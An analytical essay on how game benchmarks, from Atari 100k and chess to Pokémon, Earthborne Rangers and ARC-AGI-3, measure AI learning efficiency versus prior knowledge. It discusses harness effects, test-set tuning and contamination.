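EfficientZero did particularly badly in Frostbite. After two hours of practice it averaged 296 points, fewer than the 356 that beginners in Tsividis and colleagues' study averaged on their first attempt. It beat the tester on more games than BBF did, but it would seem strange for a person to learn half the games brilliantly and barely begin to learn some of the others.

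#### The choice of games

The choice of the 26 games also favours machines. Kaiser and colleagues kept only games on which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 decisions. That was sensible for comparing algorithms, since a game that no program can learn doesn't show which algorithm is better. But it makes the test a poor comparison of programs with people, because it leaves out the games that programs learn most slowly.

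Kapturowski and colleagues object that such a tight limit encourages researchers to concentrate on games that are easy to explore. The benchmark's 26 games don't include Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!, where many otherwise strong agents fail. Kapturowski and colleagues' agent, MEME, needed nearly a thousand times the two-hour allowance to pass the human score on all 57 Atari games. In 2022, then, agents still learned the hardest Atari games far less efficiently than humans.

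#### Tuning on the test

Another problem is that researchers know the games in advance and choose their agents' settings by testing them on those games. Nobody counts that play as the agent's experience. If a team tries 20 combinations of settings on a game, it has used 37 hours of play to design the final agent, in addition to the agent's own two hours.

This can go as far as choosing settings separately for each game. Lim and colleagues trained JEDI with two batch sizes (the number of examples the network processes in each update) and reported the better result for each game. They disclose this, but picking the better of two results raises the average even if they differ only by chance. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes a milder case where the researchers tuned a setting on two of the benchmark's games and then used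 it for all 26.

I don't think tuning explains most of the progress. A few dozen settings hold far too little information to describe how to play Breakout, and BBF still has to learn the roughly 39 million adjustable numbers in its network from its own play. But the right settings can make an agent learn faster on games of this kind, and in Chollet's terms that help comes from the developers.

Schwarzer and colleagues tested this by running BBF on 29 Atari games outside the benchmark. They also added a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it had just chosen. Both BBF and DQN scored lower on these 29 games than on the benchmark's 26. On both sets, BBF roughly matched a DQN agent that had trained on 500 times as much play. Most of BBF's design choices helped more on the new games than on the old ones.

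This is good evidence that the settings weren't specific to the 26 games. It doesn't show developer-aware generalization, because researchers had also been studying the other 29 games for years. A stronger test would use games that BBF's designers had never seen, with the settings fixed beforehand.

#### One agent for many games

Like DQN, most of these agents need a separate network for each game, while the tester was one person who played all the games.

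Some researchers have now trained a single agent on all the Atari 100k games. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports a mean score of 1.10 for such an agent. An earlier method that trains a separate model for each game scored 1.14, but used twice as many parameters in total. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) reports a median score of 0.77 with one model for all the games.

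These results weaken the objection that each agent can play only one game. But an agent that learns 26 games together doesn't necessarily learn a twenty-seventh any faster, and on the efficiency reading, intelligence depends on how quickly an agent learns something new. Researchers could test this by giving such an agent a new game and comparing its progress with that of an agent starting from scratch.

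A program can also do well with little play if it starts with a lot of knowledge. In *Code to Control* (2026), a language model writes a program to play each game and revises it based on the results. On six Atari games, these programs outscored PPO agents that had trained for 100,000 steps. PPO wasn't designed for such short training, so it is a weak baseline. The language model also has a great deal of knowledge from its earlier training, so by Chollet's formula its low need for practice is much less impressive than BBF's.

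## Language models playing games they were not built for

The agents in Atari 100k started with random networks, and most of them learned a single game. Large language models such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude and Gemini have already been trained on much of what people have published about games, and a single model can play chess, explore a Pokémon game and write a program that plays StarCraft. These models are far more general than AlphaZero or BBF, but their results are harder to interpret, because good play may come from reasoning about the game or from recall of how other people played it.

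A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, including game records, rulebooks and walkthroughs. Its developers then train it, often by reinforcement learning, to reason before answering and to use software tools. To play a game, it needs a harness, the software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Companies don't publish everything they train on, so outsiders usually can't rule out that a model has practised a particular game.

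### Chess as a kind of text

Chess players write their games down in a standard notation, so a language model trained on enough of these records can play by continuing one. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, released in September 2023, was the first to do this well. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites an estimate of about 1750 Elo for it.

Elo ratings predict results. A player rated *R* who meets an opponent rated *R*<sub>opp</sub> should score on average

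$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{opp}} - R)/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 0.91.

Most later models played worse. In *LLM CHESS*, a 2025 benchmark, only OpenAI's o3 scored above the average Chess.com user's rating of 611. Google's Kaggle platform launched its Game Arena in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight language models, which had to play from text without tools. o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Hikaru Nakamura, commenting on the match, said Grok had made many mistakes and o3 hadn't, according to the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament*. Elon Musk said xAI had "spent almost no effort on chess".

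A knockout tournament is a poor way to rank players, so Kaggle also had every model play every other one, with more than 40 games per pair in the first ranking, as Chessdom reports. By early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the ranking, according to Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*.

A separate project, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, includes newer models. It estimates ratings on the chess site Lichess's scale by having models play each other and programs of known strength. The table shows some of its results from mid-November 2026.

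| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | $0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high effort | February 2026 | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | $3.95 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | at least $1.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | about $2.09 |
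| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | $0.04 |
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | April 2026 | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | at least $4.20 |
| Random legal moves | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82–95 | 204 | $0.15 |

The top rating corresponds to about 2130 on the scale of the international chess federation (FIDE), the level of a strong club player. Most of the new models have played so few games that their ranking is uncertain. People would probably do better against the models than the ratings suggest, since people look for and exploit an opponent's weaknesses.

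GPT-4 rates below a player that moves at random, because the random player always moves legally. A model that makes an illegal move gets one more try, and loses the game if that move is also illegal. GPT-4's first attempt was illegal about 13% of the time. If its second attempts were illegal just as often, it would forfeit about half of all 40-move games.

These ratings don't follow general ability very closely. GPT-5.5 came out more than two and a half years after GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and is much better at most other things, but its chess rating is over 1,100 points lower. GPT-6 Astra, released five months after GPT-5.5, rated nearly 1,500 points higher. OpenAI may have put more chess into the newer model's training, or the model may be better at calculating moves, but we can't tell which from the ratings. Given these gaps, we shouldn't infer much about a language model's general intelligence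 from its chess, whether it plays well or badly.

Dedicated chess engines are still much stronger. Stockfish has passed 3700 Elo, according to Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*. If that rating were on the same scale as Gemini 4 Carbon's, Gemini would score about one point in 4,400 games under the Elo formula. The scales differ, so this is only a rough indication of the gap.

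*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a version of Llama, Meta's language model, that researchers trained on chess until it reached a grandmaster-level rating of about 2630. The type of network therefore isn't what holds language models back. A language model can also play well if it has a chess engine inside it. In October 2026, researchers at Princeton did this with a model called Queen, which contains a network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen rates 2697 with that network and 514 without it. The language model lost all 32 of its games once the researchers removed the engine. It had learned to put the engine's judgment into words, which is useful for teaching chess but doesn't improve the engine's play.

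### Swapping the knights and bishops

Changing a game's rules slightly can separate memory from reasoning. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models whether short chess openings were legal, first under ordinary rules and then with the knights and bishops swapped at the start. In ordinary chess, White can begin by moving the knight from g1 to f3. After the swap, that knight starts on f1, and anyone who knows how a knight moves can work out that it can reach e3 or g3 in one move but not f3.

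GPT-4 did much better than chance on ordinary openings but about as well as guessing on the altered ones. This suggests that it relied more on the many openings it had read than on applying the rules for each piece. KataGo had similar trouble with unfamiliar rings of stones, though GPT-4 was also given a plain-English description of the change and still couldn't use it reliably.

GPT-4 played chess very badly even under normal rules, so this doesn't tell us how well a model rated around 2000 would play under changed rules. The rating project could easily test this with Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. The project already gives models the current position as text, so it could start some games from shuffled positions and calculate a second rating. If a model's rating fell much further than the ratings of humans who are about as strong at ordinary chess,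 its skill would depend more on familiar positions than theirs does.

### An obscure board game, ten times over

Another approach is to pick a game that few people have written about. The research group Epoch AI chose Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. Epoch's benchmark, EBR-bench, covers the first five days of the game's campaign, with 21 possible objectives. An experienced player needs two to four hours to play through the five days once.

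The game's main difficulty is fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so fatigue also shortens the day. A good player deals with threats using few resources before pursuing an objective.

In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that language models didn't improve over 30 playthroughs. They had the full rules, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards to fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few different decks, although most of their games didn't count. With an experienced player's advice, the models completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives but stayed far below the expert's 20.

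The models weren't bad for beginners. Epoch AI guessed that most new players would do worse on their first attempt. The July results are a clear example of the difference between skill and learning, because the models had decent skill at an unfamiliar game, apparently from general knowledge, but showed almost no ability to improve through practice.

According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored above the median human on average and occasionally matched the best human. The human scores come from an experiment in which 15 people with varying experience of the game were given the same ten playthroughs as the models, though two dropped out. People and models were both scored on the better of their last two games.

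A high score may still come from knowledge, so Epoch AI also measured learning directly. It compared a model's score after eight practice games with its score when it had to do its best in two games without practice. At first the difference was around zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two to three.

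Astra found a card that lets the player avoid much of the fatigue and travel. The best human player had also used it, and earlier models had played it without identifying how powerful it was. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to test a broader range of abilities than finding a single trick. The ban is reasonable, although discovering a strong strategy that other models had missed is also a form of learning. Astra's published score comes from the version of the game without the card.

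This is closer to Chollet's idea of a fair comparison than almost anything in chess or Atari, because people and models get the same number of games. Their priors still differ, since some participants had played Earthborne Rangers before and the models had read about many other card games. Epoch AI also recruited only a small sample of people, from its staff's personal and professional contacts. Still, the results available by October refuted any claim made in July that language models couldn't learn a game by playing it.

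### Pokémon, with and without a walkthrough

Pokémon games became a popular test because they take a person about 25 hours to finish and depend more on planning than on quick reactions. The player explores towns and caves, trains a team of creatures, and has to win badges from eight gym leaders before the final battles.

In February 2025 an Anthropic researcher, David Hershey, began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at Pokémon Red. The model never finished the game and often got stuck for hours, according to Tom's Guide's *Pokémon reveals what AI still gets wrong*. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May, but took far more steps than an average person. In August, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, while o3 took 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

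Such numbers don't reliably rank the companies' models, because their harnesses were different. Some harnesses read the player's exact position from the game's memory, draw maps, or find a route to any place the model names. A "step" can also mean one button press or several. Model vision was poor in 2025, so engineers gave a lot of help, and a run with that much help measures their work along with the model's. When Adam Binksmith's project gave seven models only general computer tools and a week to finish as many games as they could, the models finished none (Binksmith, *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*).

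By mid-2026, models needed much less help. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from screenshots alone, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the same. But harnesses still matter. On ARC-AGI-3, the subject of the next section, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Anthropic published no step count or cost for its vision-only Pokémon run, so a blogger called qingze built a harness that showed Fable 5 only the screen and its own notes. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that the model won the first badge in a Chinese translation of FireRed after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40.

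Then qingze read the model's notes. At turn 78, the model had written that its rival would pick the creature Charmander and that it would have to fetch Oak's Parcel from the next town. The game didn't mention the parcel until 141 turns later. The instructions had told the model not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but it's hard to see how it could have obeyed, because reading a health bar also takes knowledge of other games, and no prompt can cleanly separate that knowledge from knowledge of the plot.

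The model clearly knew FireRed, but that doesn't show whether it needed that knowledge. It also learned some things by playing. After walking into a ledge, it found a way around, noted that it could only cross ledges downhill, and had no further trouble with them.

For comparison, qingze ran the same model on Pokémon Crystal, where it spent 763 turns failing to cross the first route. The model may remember Crystal in less detail, which is the explanation qingze prefers, but this was one run of each game, and Crystal is also famous and has plenty of walkthroughs. The model may simply have met a harder obstacle. GPT-5.1 had already finished Crystal in about 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro in about 424, both with more elaborate harnesses.

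A better control is a game that didn't exist when the model was trained. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have read a guide to that game, though it had surely read many about the first Slay the Spire. This was a single win that OpenAI had every reason to publicize, so it shows that the model can transfer what it knows to a sequel, but not how reliably.

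### Many unfamiliar games at once

Test suites avoid relying on one flattering game. BALROG (2024) ranges from simple grid puzzles to the very hard dungeon game NetHack. The best models at its launch made about a third of the possible progress overall and almost none in NetHack. VideoGameBench (2025) uses commercial games from the 1990s, and the best model completed 0.48% of a game on average when it had to play in real time.

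In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tried to make a suite of games that models couldn't have memorized. They started from popular games on Apple's App Store and on Steam, a store for computer games, and had a language model write a simplified version of each. People then played these versions and asked for corrections. The researchers published 10 of the 100 games and kept the rest secret.

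The 106 human players each tried ten games for two minutes apiece. The models also got two minutes of game time, but the game paused every second while they chose their next moves, so many of them took at least 20 minutes. The researchers scored each game as

$$\text{score} = \text{clip}\!\left(100 \times \frac{\text{model's points}}{\text{median human's points}},\; 1,\; 10{,}000\right)$$

where "clip" raises anything below 1 to 1 and lowers anything above 10,000 to 10,000. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the 100 scores together and takes the hundredth root. The best model scored 8.5, where the median human scores 100.

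The 8.5% is a geometric mean, which drops sharply when a model fails some games completely, so it understates how well the model usually played. A model that equalled the median human on half the games and got nowhere on the other half would score only 10%. The models in this study got nowhere on 30–40% of the games. If we assume 35% for the best model, it must have averaged about 27% on the others, which is still weak play.

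The models did about equally badly on puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions don't seem to be the main reason. They had the most trouble with games that require memory, planning, or working out how the game behaves.

The models in the study, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025. Later models went from no measurable learning to clear gains on Earthborne Rangers within three months, so these scores are probably a poor guide to the best models now. They are still good evidence about the 2025 models, which already wrote software and solved hard mathematics problems but did worse than a typical adult at casual phone games.

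Keeping games secret stops developers from training models on them directly, but a model's training data may still cover the popular game that each one imitates. The human players may know that game too.

### What the two readings make of this

Language models support the skill reading better than any chess or Go program does. AlphaZero would easily beat all of them at chess, but it can't play Pokémon at all. Legg and Hutter's formula should therefore rank a language model that plays mediocre chess far above AlphaZero, and the generality scale of Morris and colleagues would also rank the language model higher.

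Developers used an enormous amount of training to give the models this breadth, but Chollet's formula for efficiency of learning counts against them only the part that helps with the task at hand. For FireRed, that part is large, because the model's priors contain most of a walkthrough and leave little to learn. For Earthborne Rangers, the model has much less relevant knowledge and must learn the rest from the rules and ten games. Opus 5.5's five extra objectives are therefore better evidence of intelligence, in Chollet's sense, than Fable 5's complete playthrough of FireRed, even though finishing FireRed sounds more impressive.

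This counts a model's general training as priors rather than experience, which seems fair if we also count the card games a human player grew up with as priors.

Language models' results are uneven in ways that neither view explains well. GPT-5.5 could barely beat random moves at chess, which is odd if breadth shows general intelligence. But GPT-6 Astra also found a strategy that earlier models had overlooked in an obscure game, which is hard to explain if these models only recite. The simplest explanation is that language models have both some general ability to learn, which has grown quickly during 2026, and large but irregular stores of knowledge. A score in one famous game reflects both in unknown proportions.

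### The price of a general player

General-purpose models are expensive to run per move. A game of chess against one of the leading models costs between about 35 cents and four dollars, while Stockfish runs on an ordinary computer for almost nothing. In 2025, *Research Notes* estimated that getting through one early cave in Pokémon Red would take 50,000 steps and cost about $1,500, or 3 cents a step. Qingze paid nearly 4 cents for each of Fable 5's decisions, so the savings since then have come from needing fewer steps. Nobody has a reliable figure for a whole game of FireRed. Qingze expects tens of thousands of decisions, but scaling up by the in-game clock gives about 158,000 and a bill of $5,800.

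A language model can start playing a new game with little preparation, however. It needs only the rules and a harness, whereas DeepMind had to train AlphaZero again for every chess variant. The general model is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a few games of something new, but a very poor one for playing millions of games of chess.

A model can also write a program that plays for it, so that the model itself doesn't have to be run for every move. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a bot for the strategy game StarCraft, which the model can test against other bots. In Chollet's terms, the language model is the intelligent system and the bot is the skill program. GPT-6 Astra's bots did best overall but won only 7% of their games against the three strongest bots written by people, who had much longer than an hour. Models that spent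 more of their hour practising against strong opponents generally did better.

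## ARC-AGI-3: games built to test learning, and how they were mastered in 2026

Language models are trained on text about most famous games, so a good score at chess or Pokémon may come partly from memory. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to rule this out by designing ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small video games, most of which it keeps secret. Players get no instructions, and their score depends on how few moves they need to work out a game and win it.

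Two sets of puzzles came before the games. Chollet published the first, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), alongside his definition of intelligence in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Chollet wrote that no existing machine-learning technique seemed able to approach these puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations, and the best contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3 did so well that ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) told readers to update all their intuitions about what AI can do. In 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles take people about five minutes each, compared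 with 30 seconds for the first set. The best contest entry that year solved 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The best in 2026 solved 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

### Games without instructions

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The controls vary from game to game, but include at most five keys, an undo key and clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The game stands still until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player can sometimes win it by luck, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

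The designers assumed only core knowledge, as Chollet had recommended. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", which removed many of the clues that help adults in ordinary video games. They also ran random players for a million moves to check that nobody could win the later levels by luck.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 hidden games to test commercial models over the internet and another 55, kept more secure, for its annual contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public set should help little. Keeping games hidden resembles Chollet's 2019 proposal for an arbiter who keeps altered games secret from developers.

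To check that people could learn the games, the foundation brought 486 members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game once, in 90-minute sessions. The foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished every level.

The foundation therefore says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and players finished the whole game in 145 of them (42%). In one game, only 2 of 14 players did. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public set, so a program that scores 100% is well above the average tester.

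### How the scoring works

The score for a finished level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where *h* is the number of actions in the human baseline and *a* is the number the agent took. If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%, on that level. Squaring makes waste expensive, so an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets only 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human median, when it could earn at most 4% anyway.

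Later levels count for more. Each level's weight is its number, so the weights in a five-level game add up to 15. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth, which earns 0.25, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The final result is the average over all games.

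The human baseline was originally the second-best tester's count on each level. This made luck too important. On at least one level the player had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest route however well they played afterwards. The foundation therefore switched to the median count among the people who finished the level. It also raised the most an agent can earn on one level from 100% to 115%, so that a single weak level needn't spoil an otherwise excellent game. (The formula in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%.)

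ARC Prize says the two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. That was true when machines scored close to zero, but the choice of baseline matters much more for an agent near human level. If the second-best person needed 15 actions and the median person 20, an agent that took 20 would score 56% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. But the foundation can't have made the change to raise a successful model's score, because the new rule already appears in the paper of April 2026, when no leading model had reached 1%.

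### From under 1% to 100%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in late March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model on the hidden games, 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. Their successors, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, also stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

In July GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The result puzzled OpenAI because the same model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics. On July 29 OpenAI published an explanation attributing the score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its earlier moves and the brief notes it had written with them, but not the reasoning behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could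 hold about 40 screens at most.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. The first keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The second, called compaction, replaces the older part of a long record with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

Claude Opus 5 scored about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%. But that score is on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, so it isn't comparable with scores on the official leaderboard.

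In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games in both ways. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with OpenAI's settings. How much the model reasoned before each move made little difference under OpenAI's settings, where it scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort. Under the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort.

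Later models closed most of the remaining gap. By December 4, when the foundation announced its 2026 contest results, GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to score 100%, again with OpenAI's settings. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%.

Much smaller systems did well too. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so they can't use a company's largest models. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The same team had won a preview contest in August 2025 with 12.58%, using a network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen and tried those. By June 2026 the team had won a milestone prize with a small open model that plays by writing Python programs, according to ARC Prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which reached 75.56% on the contest's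 public leaderboard in nine hours on one graphics processor. It runs a compressed version of an open language model with 176 billion parameters, which is small only compared with the leading companies' models.

### How the models learned the games

The successful systems mostly worked by writing down the rules of a game as they discovered them. ARC Prize examined Astra's notes and found that it had invented a shorthand for each game. For example, in a game with extendable coloured mechanisms, it recorded each mechanism's length, the screen position of each control and the changes it planned to make, in order. In another, it recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Other models had kept similar notes, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

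When the foundation let Astra run its own code, it built a small set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols move. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

Checking predictions is central to Schema, a harness built by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* compares the harness to the way a physicist works. The language model first decides which cells make up an object and which of its properties to track. It then writes a program that predicts how each action changes those properties, and tests the program against the record of play so far. If a prediction fails, the model revises the program. If the predictions hold, it can try out plans inside the program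 without using actions in the real game.

With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games before Astra came out. The figure is slightly inflated, because Zeng and colleagues used Fable 5 to rerun every game on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80 and kept the better result. Still, it suggests models available in July could already learn most of the public games if the surrounding software made them test their ideas.

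Frieder's system does something similar with files. It plays a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records what it has confirmed and ruled out. The files remain available when the model's context fills up. The network's weights don't change during a game, so all the learning takes place in these files and the current context.

This is close to how EMPA, the program with human-like assumptions, learned its colour-block games. But EMPA's engineers had given it a language for the rules, while Astra had to invent its own notation and find out which object it controlled. An agent that writes down a rule such as "my paddle should follow the ball" can also notice when the prediction fails. The Atari agents that learned Pong had no such statement to check.

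### Which score is the real one?

The gap between the two harnesses isn't peculiar to OpenAI. The table shows the scores of four recent models on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's settings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The foundation has good reasons to be cautious about harnesses. It wants to compare models under identical conditions and to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who prepared it. In early tests, a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had developed it on a few of the public games, and the strategy evidently didn't carry over to every new one. As an extreme case, the foundation released a harness that scores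 100% on the public set by replaying human moves.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* applies this suspicion to Astra. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the test at 99.9%, but omits the lower figure. The Next Web objects that OpenAI declared the AGI era based on this score, when the foundation's own software had produced 62.7% and the foundation wasn't claiming AGI.

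OpenAI has the stronger argument about learning. Its settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and they contain no information about the games. Human testers also remembered their reasoning, and they would presumably have done much worse if they had forgotten it after every key press and had only a few notes. Chollet also accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, provided nobody developed them for ARC-AGI-3. According to The Decoder, he rules out a harness that was made to solve the benchmark or that contains knowledge about its format.

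The Next Web's headline also overstates the harness's contribution. With nearly the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. Most of the improvement between July and September must therefore have come from the model.

The standard score is still useful as a measure of how well a model records what it will need later. Astra could write any notes it wanted, and it evidently left out things it needed. People sometimes have to hand a job to a colleague who knows only what they are told, and a generally capable system should be able to do this too. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can lose much less under the same restriction. The foundation now publishes both scores, which seems the best solution because they measure different things.

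### The forecast that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected machines to remain less efficient than people in their use of actions. It thought that even a program that finished a game might need far more exploration than a person would. ARC Prize now says this is true of brute-force methods but not of the leading models, which generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood how a game works.

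In a run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The comparison is demanding because the median includes only people who finished the level.

This undermines a belief that often accompanied the efficiency definition of intelligence, that machines get their skill from practice and only people learn quickly. It doesn't refute the definition itself, under which learning hidden games in fewer moves than people is much stronger evidence of intelligence than beating a champion at Go. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* still described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation that leads to paradigm-shifting innovation as "well outside our reach". About five months later, machines were adapting that efficiently on these games, though whether they can produce such innovation is a separate question.

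The number of actions isn't a perfect measure of learning, however. People had limited time and earned $5 for each game they finished, so they had a reason to hurry but no reason to limit their key presses. Pressing a few keys to see what happens is often quicker than thinking. The models weren't told how the foundation would score them either, but they had no time limit for reasoning between moves. This difference may explain part of Astra's advantage.

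Action counts also combine finding out how a game works with carrying out a plan, so a player who learns no faster but plans better will use fewer actions. The foundation has estimated the fewest actions each level needs for someone who already understands it. Subtracting that number from the number a player actually used would better show how much the player needed to explore. Suppose a level needs at least 20 actions, a person takes 40 and a model takes 30. The model used a quarter fewer actions in total but half as many extra ones, 10 instead of 20. Some of those extra actions would still be planning mistakes, so the subtraction wouldn't fully isolate learning.

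### Prior knowledge and practice on similar games

A defender of human learning can reply that ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience a player needs within a game, but not the prior knowledge that Astra's efficiency depends on. Astra's training text surely included descriptions of many puzzle games and of the algorithms for solving them. Excluding letters and pictures of keys from the games doesn't remove this advantage.

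This is true, but priors can't count for more than 1 in Chollet's formula, and the action counts suggest that Astra needed less new experience than people did. Its score could fall far below a person's only if it already had most of the solution to each game. The foundation kept the games secret and made them unlike existing ones to prevent this. But the shortest program that wins such a game may consist largely of general methods for recognizing objects and searching for routes, which Astra already had. People had some of these methods too, and nobody can say whether they or Astra started with more.

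Nor can general reading be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 had also trained on a vast amount of text, and it scored 0.2%.

Deliberate practice is a more serious possibility. Developers can have a model invent puzzles of a certain type, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this produces millions of examples, and with enough of them the hidden puzzles are no longer very new to the model. *ARC Prize 2025* calls this knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorizes particular training examples. Here it can reason about unfamiliar cases, but only those close to what its training covered.

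The foundation believes that this happened with the earlier puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. One clue came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave it grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or any colours, and its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. The model had evidently seen many ARC puzzles during training.

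The same could have happened with the games, since anyone can write a program that generates similar ones, and outsiders don't know everything that Astra trained on. Frieder's entry was openly specialized. Nobody trained it on the test games, but one of its selected submissions used weights that had received further reinforcement learning. The contest scores are therefore weaker evidence of general learning ability than the same scores from a model that nobody had prepared for the test.

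Even if Astra practised on lookalikes, it still had to work out 55 hidden games with their own rules. A person who has spent years on puzzle games gets better at new ones, and most of us would call that learning. Astra also scored above the median person on Earthborne Rangers, a card game that looks nothing like an ARC game. Its ability is therefore probably not confined to coloured grids, though this result doesn't show how much practice on similar games contributed. Researchers could find out more by building equally unfamiliar games in a different format, and by letting some people practise on lookalikes before testing them.

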